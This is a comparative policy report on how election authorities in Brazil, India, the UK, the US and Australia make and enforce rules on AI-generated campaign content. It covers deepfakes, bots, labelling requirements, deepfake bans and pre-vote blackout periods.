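# How Election Authorities Govern AI-Enabled Campaigning: Institutional Designs Compared

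## Election authorities and what AI changes in campaigns

An election authority is the public body, or group of bodies, that runs a country's elections or supervises its campaigns. In most countries it is a commission, in others a government ministry, and in a few a court. These bodies now also have to deal with generative AI, software that produces text, images, voices and video on request. Campaigns, their supporters and people who want to disrupt the vote all use it.

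Governments and election authorities have responded very differently to AI in campaigns. IDP (2026), a Brazilian teaching and research institute, mapped more than 40 laws, bills, resolutions and guides on the subject in 16 jurisdictions. Singapore's parliament banned realistic but false digital depictions of candidates in online election advertising. The Australian Electoral Commission offers voters and campaigns advice about AI and refers them to advertising rules in a 1918 act. An authority's legal powers determine what it can do about a fake video, and many authorities have powers over only one part of an election.

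### Running the vote and supervising the campaign

The ACE Project, an online reference work on election administration, lists five essential tasks in running an election: deciding who is eligible to vote, receiving and checking nominations, conducting the polling, counting the votes and adding up the totals. None of them concerns what candidates and their supporters tell voters. Supervising the campaign, which means enforcing rules on advertising, spending and conduct, is a separate task that a country may give to the same body, a different one or several. *Independence in Electoral Management* (Joseph, 2021) describes supervisory bodies that set standards within the limits of election law, monitor compliance and impose sanctions, often in one narrow field such as campaign finance.

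An authority with power only over the vote can still correct false information about voting, including what AI produces. When Demos, a British think tank, tested chatbots on a single day before the 2026 Scottish election, ChatGPT got the date wrong by more than two months (Lepper, 2026, *Almost one in three voters saw ‘deepfake’ AI content of candidates*). If someone clones a candidate's voice, the same authority cannot order anyone to act, but it can ask a platform to do so or refer the matter to the police. Legislators can also change an authority's powers. In 2014, Joseph recounts, Canada's parliament reduced Elections Canada's power to investigate campaign irregularities and allowed its chief electoral officer to speak publicly only about voting procedures.

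International IDEA, the intergovernmental organisation that published Joseph's primer, sorts authorities into three models. Electoral courts differ enough from all three to count as a fourth type.

- An independent commission organises elections outside the executive branch and manages its own budget. Australia and Canada both have one.
- In a government-run system, a ministry or local authorities organise elections as part of ordinary administration, as in Denmark and Singapore.
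- In a mixed system, a ministry or local government organises the vote while a separate, independent body sets policy and supervises. France works this way.
- An electoral court settles election disputes and, in some countries, runs elections too. Costa Rica has one, and Brazil's also writes the campaign rules that it goes on to enforce.

The independent commission is by far the most common model. Birch and Van Ham (2017), in *Getting away with foul play*, counted 102 independent commissions among 151 countries, against 25 government-run systems and 24 mixed ones, using International IDEA's classification from 2006. Countries rarely switch models. Joseph found only 17 changes worldwide between 2006 and 2021, and all the recent ones were towards the independent commission. Most authorities will therefore keep the same basic design through several generations of AI tools.

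### Formal and practical independence

Formal independence is an election authority's legal separation from the government, as set by rules on who appoints its members, how secure their terms are, who sets its budget and what it can decide alone. Practical independence is how far the authority acts without pressure from the government or parties. An authority can have strong formal independence but little practical independence. Commissions in Kenya and South Africa, for example, have faced budget shortfalls or cuts over several election cycles, and governments can exploit this financial dependence. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD), a British public body, makes this point in *Understanding election commissions as interdependent institutions*.

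Comparative research finds that formal and practical independence are only loosely related. Birch and Van Ham studied 1,047 national elections held between 1990 and 2012, using ratings by country experts from V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy. Formal independence had no significant effect on the integrity of elections. In the raw figures, countries with government-run systems scored higher on integrity than those with independent commissions, probably because many countries created a commission in response to elections that were already going badly. Practical independence had a strong effect. Moving from the lowest rating to the highest was associated with an increase of 1.3 points on an integrity scale from 0 to 4. The experts judged the authority fully impartial in 29% of the elections and almost impartial in another 31%.

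James, Loeber and colleagues (2019), in *Who runs elections and how can they be improved*, drew on surveys of election authorities around the world and similarly concluded that practical independence is "only weakly related" to institutional design. However, Nascimento (2026), in *Do Formal rules matter*, examined 157 elections and found that some formal rules are associated with autonomy in practice. Authorities had less autonomy when political parties supervised them and more when their heads had secure terms. Unexpectedly, government-run authorities also had more. These differences are modest compared with the effect of a country's general level of democracy, and that democracy score already includes V-Dem's rating of the election authority, which inflates the model's fit. Still, the results suggest that comparisons of election authorities should consider the rules about who can supervise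 or dismiss the people running them, not just the type of institution.

Election authorities can also lose independence in practice while the law stays the same. *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), recorded a significant fall in the autonomy of election authorities in 28 countries between 2015 and 2025. Over much of that period, the few countries that changed their formal model moved towards independence.

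Other institutions can make up for a weak election authority. Birch and Van Ham found that independent courts, free media and an active civil society protected elections most where the authority was under political control. In The Gambia in 2005, the electoral commission planned to let people vote even if their names were missing from the main register, but the High Court blocked the plan the day before the by-elections. It is unclear whether this finding carries over to AI, because the study's integrity measure counts vote buying, intimidation, violence and ballot-stuffing, which are different problems from online campaigning.

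### Synthetic media, bots and microtargeting

Synthetic media is text, audio, images or video that AI has produced or substantially altered. A deepfake is realistic synthetic media that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. Days before Ireland's 2025 presidential vote, a deepfake video showed one of the candidates, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. The Scottish Election Study (2026) cited the case as a warning. Much synthetic media is less dramatic. *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* (2026), a review by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes an independent candidate in Glasgow who shared AI-generated videos of himself supposedly meeting voters and speaking at rallies before the British elections of May 2026. Full Fact also found a fake image of an MP and a fake set of street interviews, though its biggest investigation of that campaign was about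 misleading bar charts, which don't require AI.

A bot is an account that poses as a person but is run wholly or partly by software. Bots often belong to networks of coordinated accounts, some of which real people may operate. In Romania in 2024, declassified intelligence documents described coordinated TikTok accounts that promoted the presidential candidate Călin Georgescu. The Constitutional Court then annulled the election results after accusations of Russian interference, which Nord and colleagues call an unprecedented step. Such a network misleads people about how many people are behind it, even if every post is true or at least lawful.

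Microtargeting means using personal data about individuals or small groups to choose who sees a political message or how it is worded. The best-known case is older than generative AI. Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked on the 2016 US presidential race, built voter profiles from the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never agreed to it. Campaigns now also use AI to make the targeted advertisements, as Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) note in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*. A regulator may never see such a message, because it appears only to the people it targets.

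Campaigns did all of this before generative AI, but it took more money, time and skill. Full Fact's *Establish stronger rules to deal with political deepfakes*, a briefing for British MPs, describes realistic fakes as now cheap and quick to make and easy to share at scale. Before the May 2026 elections, experts and politicians told PoliticsHome, a British political news site, that they feared a flood of synthetic content more than a single viral deepfake. CETaS, the security research centre of the Alan Turing Institute in London, found that people used AI around elections in 2025 for financial scams and attempts to lower turnout, as well as for ordinary disinformation.

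The best count of campaigns' own AI content comes from Gueorguieva and colleagues, who ran AI detectors over text and images from the websites, X accounts and emails of 12,977 candidates for US office between 2023 and 2025. Detectable AI content rose significantly over that time, campaigns often did not disclose it, and challengers produced more of it than incumbents. Detectors make mistakes, and the sample leaves out video and audio, so the study cannot give a full total. Gueorguieva and colleagues also cite a Wesleyan Media Project estimate that advertisers spent nearly $80 million airing AI ads on television in the 2026 election cycle.

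Generative AI also made it easy to imitate a real person. In October 2023 a TikTok account posted cloned recordings of Sudan's former president, Omar al-Bashir, criticising the country's military leaders, according to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026). Politicians can also now dismiss real recordings as fakes. Earlier that year the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol had said a leaked recording of himself was made with AI, but investigators found it was genuine. Researchers call the advantage that deepfakes give to people who lie about real recordings the "liar's dividend". An authority that takes on deepfakes has to be able to rule on both suspected fakes and politicians' claims that recordings of them are fake.

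### What voters say they have seen

Demos and the polling company Opinium surveyed 2,005 UK adults online for *AI, elections and online misinformation* (2026) between 30 April and 6 May 2026, just before local and devolved elections, and weighted the answers to represent the population. Thirty per cent recalled coming across at least one deepfake or other AI-made video, audio clip or still picture about a candidate or politician in the run-up to the vote, and 16% said this had happened more than five times, as Cooke (2026) reported in The Independent. Demos estimated that the 30% represented around 16.5 million adults. Another 39% were unsure whether they had come across any such material.

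These figures measure what people believe they saw, since nobody checked the items. A respondent may count a crudely edited real clip as AI and miss a convincing fake, and more respondents doubted that they could spot a deepfake (43%) than felt confident (38%). In a study of Sudan, Mohamed coded 106 of the most-liked comments under a post sharing a fake recording of the army chief. Of these comments, 82% expressed distrust of the post, but only about a tenth of the reasons coded had to do with AI. Distrust of the person who posted it was much more common. The sample is small and comes from a civil war, but it suggests that people often judge whether something is fake by who shared it and whether it suits their side.

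The survey question was also broad. Donald Trump was the most common subject, named by 45%, ahead of Keir Starmer on 36% and Nigel Farage on 27%. Only 30% of the sample had seen anything, so the 45% must be a share of that group, or about one adult in seven. Trump was not standing in any British election, so the 30% does not measure how many people saw fakes of UK candidates. It also cannot show how many separate items were in circulation (one popular clip could account for many answers), who made them, whether they broke any rule, or whether they changed any votes. An authority would need the posts themselves and data from the platforms to establish that.

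### Six steps and five tests

An authority that wants to act against AI-enabled campaigning must complete several steps and can fail at any of them. A body with the legal power to do so must make a rule and define which content or conduct it covers. Detection means finding an item and establishing what it is. Removal can be ordered, with a penalty for refusal, or requested, in which case the platform may decline. Punishment, such as a fine or the loss of a candidacy, falls on those who made or spread the item. Cooperation with platforms and AI developers affects every other step because these companies hold the data, host the accounts and build the tools.

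American experience suggests that the first step may achieve little alone. Between 2019 and 2025, twenty-six US states passed laws that prohibit deceptive AI content in elections or require its disclosure. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that candidates in those states did not produce measurably less AI content overall, although there was a modest difference in federal races. Because the laws mostly cover "materially deceptive" content and the detectors counted AI content of every kind, this comparison cannot show that the laws fail against deepfakes. But state election boards often lack the technical capacity to monitor new technology, and campaigns that don't expect to be checked have little reason to change.

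Five tests help to judge whether a design holds up:

- Speed is the time between an item's publication and the authority's action, set against the days left before the vote.
- Reach is how far the authority's powers extend to the people and companies responsible, including anonymous accounts and firms abroad.
- Accuracy is how reliably the authority acts on content that breaks the rule and leaves lawful content alone.
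- Adaptability is the ability to change rules and methods between one election and the next as the technology changes.
- Legitimacy is the willingness of parties, voters and courts to accept the authority's decisions as lawful and fair.

A design that does well on one test may do badly on another, and the most direct conflict is between speed and accuracy. An authority deciding whether to order a recording removed hours before polling has little time to establish whether it is genuine. If an election authority had accepted Ardol's claim in 2023 that a recording was fake, it would have suppressed a genuine recording.

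## Where an authority's power to make AI rules comes from

An election authority can act on a fake video within hours only if it already has a rule to apply. Legislatures usually make these rules, and authorities tend to have little or no power to issue binding rules without a new act of parliament. Brazil's Congress delegated rule-making to a court. India's election commission relies on a general clause in the constitution. The British commission has to wait for parliament, and the American one can make rules but needs votes from both parties.

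### Brazil: a court with a deadline

Brazil's electoral courts, headed by the Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, TSE), date from 1932. Fernando Neisser, a Brazilian election lawyer, explained their origin in Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice*. Many Brazilians regarded elections under the Old Republic (1889–1930) as fraudulent, and the reformers who came to power in 1930 distrusted legislators, who had a direct interest in the results. Judges seemed the safer choice because they did not stand for election.

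The power of Brazil's Tribunal Superior Eleitoral to write campaign rules rests on ordinary statutes. The Electoral Code allows the court to issue resolutions on how to apply election law. Article 105 of the 1997 elections act, which the court cited in its *Resolução nº 23.735* (2024), requires it to issue its instructions by 5 March of the election year, after a public hearing. The court may not restrict rights or set penalties different from those in the act.

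This cycle is much older than generative AI. The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral issued *Resolução n° 20.106* (1998) on 4 March of that year, and its *Resolução n° 20.562* (2000) already covered campaigning on the internet. Neisser traces the court's wider authority over digital technology to a 2009 reform, when Congress accepted that technology often changes faster than legislation. Under Article 57-J of the elections act, the court must now regulate online campaigning according to the tools in use at each election.

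The court approved its first rules written for AI, Resolution 23.732, on 27 February 2024, a week before the deadline in the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (2024) calendar for that year's municipal elections. They required labels on AI-made campaign material and banned deepfakes that help or harm a candidacy. For the general elections of October 2026 the court revised them, and the record attached to the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) makes it possible to follow the process almost day by day:

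- On 15 December 2025 the court's president, Cármen Lúcia, put a fellow judge, Nunes Marques, in charge of the revision and set up a working group. Its members included the court's contact with the national data protection authority.
- Brazil's regional electoral courts sent in suggestions, and on 4 February 2026 the court held a public hearing on the draft. The campaign resolution attracted 326 contributions, the second-highest number for any of the resolutions under revision.
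- On 2 March the seven judges approved the text unanimously. It took effect on publication.

The revision took eleven weeks and ended seven months before the vote. ARTIGO 19 (2026), a free-expression organisation, counts it among 14 resolutions that the court adopted for 2026.

In 1998 and 2000 the court wrote a new set of campaign rules for each election. Resolution 23.755 instead amends a standing resolution from December 2019, which the court had already amended in 2021 and 2024. The 2024 duty to label AI content therefore stayed in force. The judges' main additions were a blackout period for new synthetic content around the vote, limits on what chatbots may tell users about candidates, and a requirement that platforms draw up compliance plans. Campaigns keep most of the rules they know, and the court doesn't have to reargue the whole text every two years.

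A fixed deadline has a drawback, because AI tools keep appearing after 5 March. The court partly allowed for this by writing the rules to cover AI "or equivalent technology". That phrase will cover a better video generator but is less likely to cover a new way of campaigning that no judge foresaw. Such a gap could last until the next revision.

Article 105 also limits what the judges can do. Neisser said a resolution can fill in practical details but cannot create a new penalty, crime or unlawful act. In 2024 the court dealt with this limit by treating a candidate's use of a prohibited deepfake as an abuse of political power and a misuse of the media, for which Brazilian courts could already cancel a candidacy or remove a winner from office. The penalty already existed, but the judges decided that this conduct incurs it, and it is fair to ask whether that decision is still a matter of practical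 detail.

Ana Paula de Barcellos, a law professor at Rio de Janeiro State University, told Courthouse News that the extent of the court's power is still contested. She finds it reasonable for the court to spell out rules that Congress has already made, for example by letting women's campaign funds pay for candidates' security. No clear statute covers AI, and she called the field "largely uncharted territory".

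Under Article 16 of Brazil's constitution, a law that changes the electoral process does not apply to an election held within a year of the law taking effect. Congress would therefore have had to pass its AI rules by October 2025 for them to cover the 2026 vote. The court could act five months later because its resolutions are supposed only to carry out existing law. The more a resolution looks like new law, the harder it is to justify exempting it from the one-year rule.

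### India: advisories under the constitution

The Election Commission of India has no statute like Brazil's Article 105 and relies instead on Article 324 of the constitution, which gives it the superintendence, direction and control of elections. In 1978, in a case brought by the candidate Mohinder Singh Gill, the Supreme Court held that this article allows the Commission to act where the statutes are silent, but that it must follow valid legislation where it exists. In April 2019 the Commission used this power to stop several politicians from campaigning for two or three days over inflammatory speeches.

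For AI, the Commission has used advisories, which are milder instruments whose binding force is limited or open to dispute. It issued three between 2024 and 2025, and they differ in legal character.

The Election Commission of India issued its first instructions on deepfakes on 6 May 2024, during a general election and days after the Delhi High Court had told it to consider a complaint about them. The Commission told parties not to publish deepfakes on their accounts and to take down any deepfake within three hours of learning about it. As authority, it cited the existing Representation of the People Act of 1951, the Information Technology Act and the Model Code of Conduct, a set of campaign standards that is not a statute and applies once the Commission has announced an election. A party that published a defamatory deepfake could already face a court case under the 1951 act, which treats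 certain false statements about a candidate as a corrupt practice. The three-hour limit was new, but it had no penalty of its own.

The second advisory, issued on 16 January 2025, required disclosure rather than imposing prohibitions as the first had. Parties and candidates had to label images, audio and video that AI had generated or altered. The Commission again relied on other law, this time the government's rules for online intermediaries. It did not specify how large the labels had to be or what would happen to a party that omitted them.

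The third advisory, issued on 24 October 2025 before the state election in Bihar, is the closest of the three to a proper rule. The Commission expressly invoked Article 324 and required a label covering at least a tenth of the visible area, or the first tenth of an audio clip. It applied the requirement to all future elections until further notice, which answers the common objection that advisories lapse when the campaign ends. But it set no penalty for a missing label. The Commission could presumably use its general power to punish a party that ignored the instruction, but a party cannot know the punishment in advance.

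India now has binding rules on synthetic media, made by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology rather than the Commission. The ministry amended its intermediary rules on 10 February 2026, with effect from 20 February. Platforms must label synthetic content and remove unlawful items within three hours of a court order or official notice, down from 36 hours. The ministry's October 2025 draft contained the same ten per cent standard as the Commission's advisory, but the final version requires only that labels be prominent and easy to notice.

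The two sets of rules are now poorly matched. A party that shrinks its label to a twentieth of the screen breaches the advisory, which carries no fixed penalty, but may still satisfy the binding rules, under which a platform that fails to comply can lose its legal protection for what users post. The government of the day, whose own party is competing in the elections, also controls the binding rules. An election commission's formal independence is of limited use if a ministry writes the rules that carry consequences.

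### The United Kingdom: waiting for parliament

The UK Electoral Commission enforces the law on political donations, spending and advertising, and issues guidance to parties and candidates. It cannot write binding rules about campaign content. It can recommend changes to laws it thinks are out of date, but MPs decide whether to act. *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, at the Conservative Party conference in October 2026: "We were set up originally to deal with money and people." He added that the Commission must work out how acts of 1983 and 2000 apply in 2026.

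The 1983 act prohibits making a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct in order to affect the result. This offence might cover some deepfakes, but it is uncertain whether it extends to fabricated audio or video. In April 2025 the Commission asked for the offence to be updated to expressly include digitally manipulated statements. A year earlier it had called on campaigners to label material made with generative AI. Unlike India's commission, which did the same seven months later, it had no constitutional power to fall back on if campaigners ignored the request.

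The law covers even less outside election periods. In October 2025 a fake video showed George Freeman, a Conservative MP, defecting to Reform UK. *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that Freeman went to the Metropolitan Police, who told him the video did not meet the legal test for a crime. He could have sued for defamation at his own expense if he had been able to identify whom to sue.

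Calls for new law go back years. In 2020 a Lords committee wanted platforms to have a duty to prevent harm to democracy, and the Online Safety Act of 2023 left it out. In May 2024 a joint committee of both houses asked the next government to consider making harmful political deepfakes illegal. The government elected that July published its plans for electoral reform a year later, recognising that misinformation threatened British democracy. Then it introduced the Representation of the People Bill, whose progress is on record in UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026):

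- 12 February 2026: the government introduced the Bill in the House of Commons.
- 2 March: MPs held the second reading, the first debate on its principles. The TSE voted through Resolution 23.755 on the same day.
- 18 March to 16 April: a committee of MPs examined the text in detail. The government had to reintroduce the Bill on 14 May, in a new session of parliament.
- 2 September: the Commons completed its remaining stages, and the Bill went to the House of Lords the next day.
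- Late November and early December: peers were still going through it in committee.

The Bill mostly concerns voting and political finance. According to its long title on the UK Parliament (2026) website, it would lower the voting age to 16, change the rules on donations and spending, revise offences and civil sanctions, disqualify people from elected office for offences involving hostility towards candidates or election staff, and deal with the disclosure of information by the Commission. When MPs returned to it in September, the first new clause listed in Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) concerned cryptocurrency donations. The Bill as introduced contained nothing on AI. Full Fact points out that ministers had also dropped two milder measures from their own policy paper, a code of conduct against misleading campaigns and a requirement to name the party behind campaign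 material.

Several peers tried to fill the gap in a Lords debate on 30 November 2026 by calling for a ban on AI-made fakes of politicians. The government refused, arguing that there is no reliable way to tell what is real. That is a serious objection to a rule that depends on software to sort real from fake, but a weaker one in a case like Freeman's, where the MP could confirm within minutes that he had not changed parties and his party could back him up. Another proposal, UK Parliament's *Amendment 223 to Representation of the People Bill*, would extend the ban on political advertising from television and radio to online video and audio. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would enforce the extended ban, so the Electoral Commission would gain no power from it.

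Clause 78 of the Bill would make the Commission more independent by abolishing the government's power to steer its work through a "strategy and policy statement". Lord Evans, then chair of the Committee on Standards in Public Life, compared that power to giving a toddler a gun. In a letter of 13 November, *Electoral Commission Independence in the House of Lords*, the campaign group Unlock Democracy asked party leaders to defend the clause because a Conservative peer, Baroness Finn, had given notice that she would oppose it. Even if the clause survives, the Commission will have no more power to make rules than it has now.

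An act would not settle matters at once either. Kambo (2026), in *Loose ends*, counted almost 300 government amendments to the Bill, many of them highly technical, including a five-page amendment on donors. Much of this complexity comes from political finance. Rangarajan told MPs that the Commission had been preparing for more than a year and still had little time to consult and train parties, candidates and volunteers. Any later rule on synthetic media would have to go through the same process, followed by the same round of guidance and training.

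Australia's election authority is in a similar position, and its head, electoral commissioner Jeff Pope, is not asking for much more power. The Queenslander's *'Biting heads off puppies'* (2026) reports on his appearance before a parliamentary committee on 14 October 2026. His commission can act against campaign material that lacks proper authorisation, educate the public and publish general corrections. It can stop misleading content only if the content concerns how to cast a vote, such as a deepfake of a minister giving false instructions for filling in the ballot paper. When MPs asked about other deepfakes, including one of the prime minister handing over a bag of cash and another of him biting the head off a puppy, Pope said the commission had no power over them.

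Pope raised the idea of a legal duty to label deepfakes, but he didn't want his commission to be responsible for the whole problem. He said that the more it has to judge what is true, the greater the risk that people will challenge its impartiality. He also warned that a complete ban might conflict with the freedom of political communication that Australian courts find implied in the constitution. In Britain, Rangarajan similarly said that the Commission should not arbitrate between candidates' rival claims and should concentrate on fakes that could undermine the election itself. Neither man's commission wants the role of Brazil's electoral court, and reformers who propose giving election commissions more power over content have to take that reluctance into account.

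### The United States: rule-making by a divided commission

The US Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces campaign finance law in federal elections and, unlike its British counterpart, can issue binding regulations. One party may hold no more than three of its six seats, and the commission needs four votes to make a rule. Congress designed it this way so that neither party could use it against the other, but the design also lets three commissioners block any rule.

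In May 2023 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, petitioned the FEC to clarify that the existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" covers deliberately deceptive AI content in campaign ads. In June the commissioners split three to three on whether to invite public comment. Public Citizen petitioned again in July, and in August the FEC agreed to take comments. In September 2024, less than two months before the presidential election, the commission declined to write a new regulation and adopted an interpretive rule instead.

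An interpretive rule explains how an agency reads a statute and creates no new duties. This one, which the FEC reached after sixteen months, confirmed that the ban applies whatever technology a person uses, including generative AI, which the law predates. The ban is narrow. It covers candidates, and people working for them, who falsely claim to act for a rival candidate or party in a damaging way, and anyone who fraudulently raises money in a candidate's name. The rule left the law's gaps in place, so a campaign that fabricates an opponent's words in an ad under its own name may well fall outside the ban, and so may an anonymous supporter.

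Then the FEC lost its quorum. Two Republican commissioners resigned and President Trump dismissed the Democrat Ellen Weintraub, so from the spring of 2025 the commission lacked the four members it needs to hold meetings, issue advisory opinions or approve enforcement. A third Republican left five months later to run for Congress, and the commission had only two members, the Democrats Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum, through most of the 2026 midterm campaign. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, put the backlog at more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year time limit for seeking civil penalties. Staff kept publishing finance reports but could not act on suspected violations.

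The commission's position may soon change. Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February 2026. A Senate committee advanced them on a party-line vote on 1 December (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*), and the full Senate scheduled its vote for the evening of 7 December. The campaign group Issue One welcomed the end of the paralysis that day, before senators had voted, in *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*.

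Even with both nominees in place, the FEC would have four members, two from each party, and would need four votes to open an investigation or make a rule, so a single commissioner could block either. Another resignation would end the quorum again, and from January a Democratic majority in the Senate will be able to reject Trump's nominees. An AI regulation before the 2028 presidential election would require all four members to agree on a subject that split the commission in 2023. The agency also has a large backlog and is losing experienced staff. States have passed their own laws, but these apply only within their borders.

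### Who should write the rules

The four routes differ greatly in speed:

| Country | Starting point | Main steps | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 15 December 2025: the court begins revising its 2024 AI rules | 4 February 2026: public hearing; 2 March: unanimous vote | Revised rules binding since March, eleven weeks after the start |
| India | Early May 2024: a court tells the Commission to consider deepfakes | 6 May 2024, 16 January 2025, 24 October 2025: advisories | Advisories still apply; ministry's binding rules for platforms since 20 February 2026, 21 months after the start |
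| United Kingdom | May 2024: a parliamentary committee raises a deepfake offence | 12 February 2026: Bill introduced; 30 November: ministers reject a ban | No new rule after two and a half years |
| United States | May 2023: first petition to the FEC | June 2023: tied vote; September 2024: interpretive rule | No new binding federal rule from the FEC after three and a half years |

The comparison slightly favors Brazil, because the court set its own starting date and was revising rules it already had, while the other three timelines start with an outside request. These differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap between eleven weeks and two or three years. India issued its first advisory in a few days, faster than anything in Brazil, which suggests that an authority can act quickly without a rule-making statute if it accepts that its instructions will be weak.

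Rules also differ in how easily they can be updated. The Brazilian court has to review its rules before every election, even if there has been no scandal. A British government has to find time in parliament to change the rules, and it may not want to return to the subject for years after passing a large elections act. The deadline in Article 105 may be as important as the power itself, because an authority with wide powers and no timetable could leave its rules untouched for a decade.

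One argument for leaving the rules to legislators is that voters can remove politicians who make bad ones, but cannot remove judges. This matters because rules on AI in campaigns restrict political speech, sometimes in the last days before a vote. In Brazil, people outside the court submitted 326 contributions, but the judges chose which suggestions to accept. The court's seven judges, three from the Supreme Court, two from another high court and two from the legal profession, also change quickly, because none may serve for more than four years. Neisser accepts that this turnover makes rulings less consistent, but thinks it is justified because it prevents any group from holding on to power. Legislatures debate more slowly but more openly. When British ministers refused a deepfake ban, they had to explain why in public, to peers who could respond.

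Legislators are candidates themselves or belong to the parties of candidates. The Brazilian reformers of 1930 saw this as a reason to keep elections out of their hands, and it applies equally to rules on AI. A governing party can delay a rule that would restrict its own campaign, or write one that mainly restricts its opponents. The British government dropped its planned code of conduct on misleading campaigns from a Bill that it controlled. No evidence shows that self-interest was the reason, but an independent authority with rule-making power would not have had that conflict of interest. A regulator with equal numbers from each party can also protect both sides from unfair rules, but the FEC's record shows that it may do so by making no rules at all.

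Other legislatures could copy the division of work in Brazil's statute without creating an electoral court. Legislators decide what is unlawful and set the maximum punishment. Before each election, the authority holds a hearing and, by a fixed date, settles practical details such as how large a label must be, what counts as a label in an audio clip, and how a platform receives notices. India's commission and ministry reached different answers on label size within four months, which is a good reason to let one body decide such details and revise them later.

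The division works only if legislators do their part, and Brazil's Congress had not done so on AI. The 1997 act gives no guidance on whether a chatbot may recommend a candidate, so the judges had to decide. João Victor Archegas, a researcher at the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, told Courthouse News that the 2026 rules in effect make the court a regulator of digital platforms. He also thought many of them important for a fair election. A statute that answered the main questions would give the same rules a firmer legal basis, provided Congress passed it at least a year before the vote.

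## Which synthetic content the rules cover

Election rules on synthetic media fall into four main types. Some require a label, some ban deepfakes, some ban even labelled synthetic media during a blackout period, and some ban false statements whatever tool produced them. Brazil has all four. South Korea and India each combine a label with a ban, and Britain has only the last type, in a narrow form. To enforce a label rule, an authority must establish that someone used AI, whereas to enforce a ban on false statements, it must establish that a claim is untrue.

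### Labels

Brazil's labelling rule binds whoever is responsible for a piece of campaign material, in any medium. The current text, which the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral revised in March 2026, covers the use of AI or "equivalent technology" to create, replace, omit, merge or overlay images or sounds, or to change their speed. The material must carry an explicit, prominent and accessible notice stating that it is fabricated or manipulated and naming the technology. The notice appears at the start of an audio clip, as a watermark on a still image, and on every page or face of a leaflet. Fixes to picture or sound quality, logos and title sequences need no label. Training slides from TRE-MT, the regional electoral court of Mato Grosso, give examples of permitted uses of AI, such as turning a studio recording into an outdoor scene.

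The labelling duty can apply before the official campaign begins. On 13 June 2026 Lindbergh Farias, a congressman who supports President Lula, posted an Instagram video of an imaginary football match in which Lula's team beat a team of his political opponents, including Flávio Bolsonaro, a senator and Lula's main challenger. In the TSE's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), the judges accepted that satire alone gave them no reason to intervene. But the figures looked real enough to confuse some viewers, who often watch short clips without context, and the video had no label. The order barred Farias from reposting the video without a label, which implies that he could repost it with one.

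The Indian Election Commission's October 2025 advisory requires synthetic images and audio clips to carry a label that fills a tenth of the item, with wording such as "AI-Generated". On a video, the label goes in a band at the top of the screen. The metadata or caption must also name whoever produced the content. The advisory is addressed to parties, candidates and their campaign representatives, so a supporter acting alone does not have to label content under it.

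A label at the start of a clip is easy to miss or cut off. Coura, Liz and Gomes (2026), in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, propose a stricter design for Brazil: a mark that stays on screen throughout, a spoken warning in the first five seconds, and a code linking to details of how the campaign used AI. The three election lawyers also object to the words "fabricated or manipulated", which are usually used to describe disinformation and make a lawful advertisement sound like a fraud. A campaign that fears this effect has a reason to hide its use of AI, which makes the rule hardest to enforce against the people it was written for.

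### Bans on deepfakes

Brazil bans deepfakes in campaign material, even if they are labelled. The 2024 rule covers any synthetic audio or video that is meant to help or harm a candidacy and invents, swaps or changes a person's appearance or voice, even if that person is dead or fictional. It applies throughout the campaign, whether or not the person shown has agreed, as the newspaper Correio Braziliense (2026) noted.

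These two Brazilian rules overlap. Coura and colleagues point out that the resolution uses the same verbs (create, replace, alter) for what a campaign may do with a label and what it may not do at all, and gives no workable test to separate them. Each side in a lawsuit can therefore cite whichever article suits it. The lawyers sent their proposed changes to the court before its February 2026 hearings, but the March revision did not resolve the conflict.

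At first the court read the ban strictly. On 8 May 2026 the TSE (2026) unanimously rejected an appeal by Evandro Leitão, a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza in 2024, against a fine of R$15,000. He had posted a TikTok video that used AI to alter the images and voices of international public figures to make them seem to support him. Leitão argued that the video was humorous and too crudely edited to fool anyone, and the regional court had agreed with him. The TSE held that the ban is "objective", meaning that altering content for electoral purposes is enough to break it, and nobody has to prove that the content could mislead voters.

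Article 82-8 of South Korea's Public Official Election Act, in force since January 2024, prohibits anyone from making, editing, distributing, screening or posting deepfakes for campaigning from 90 days before an election until election day. It defines deepfakes as AI-made sound, images or video that are hard to tell from reality. Before the 90 days begin, a campaign may use such material if it labels it as AI-made. The ban applies even if the person depicted consents, so candidates cannot use lifelike avatars of themselves during those 90 days.

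India's October 2025 advisory tells parties not to publish content that misrepresents someone's identity, appearance or voice without their consent and is likely to mislead voters. A party can therefore use a labelled clone of its own leader's voice if the leader consents, but not a deceptive clone of a rival's.

### Blackout periods

In March 2026 Brazil's electoral court added a ban that applies even to labelled content. From 72 hours before the vote to 24 hours after it, nobody may publish, republish or pay to promote new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure. Read literally, the rule counts both periods from the end of voting, so the blackout for the first round on Sunday 4 October 2026 lasted from Thursday to Monday. Nunes Marques, the judge who drafted the revision, said the aim was to exclude unwelcome surprises at the most critical time.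 A false video that appears the night before a vote can reach millions before anyone can answer it.

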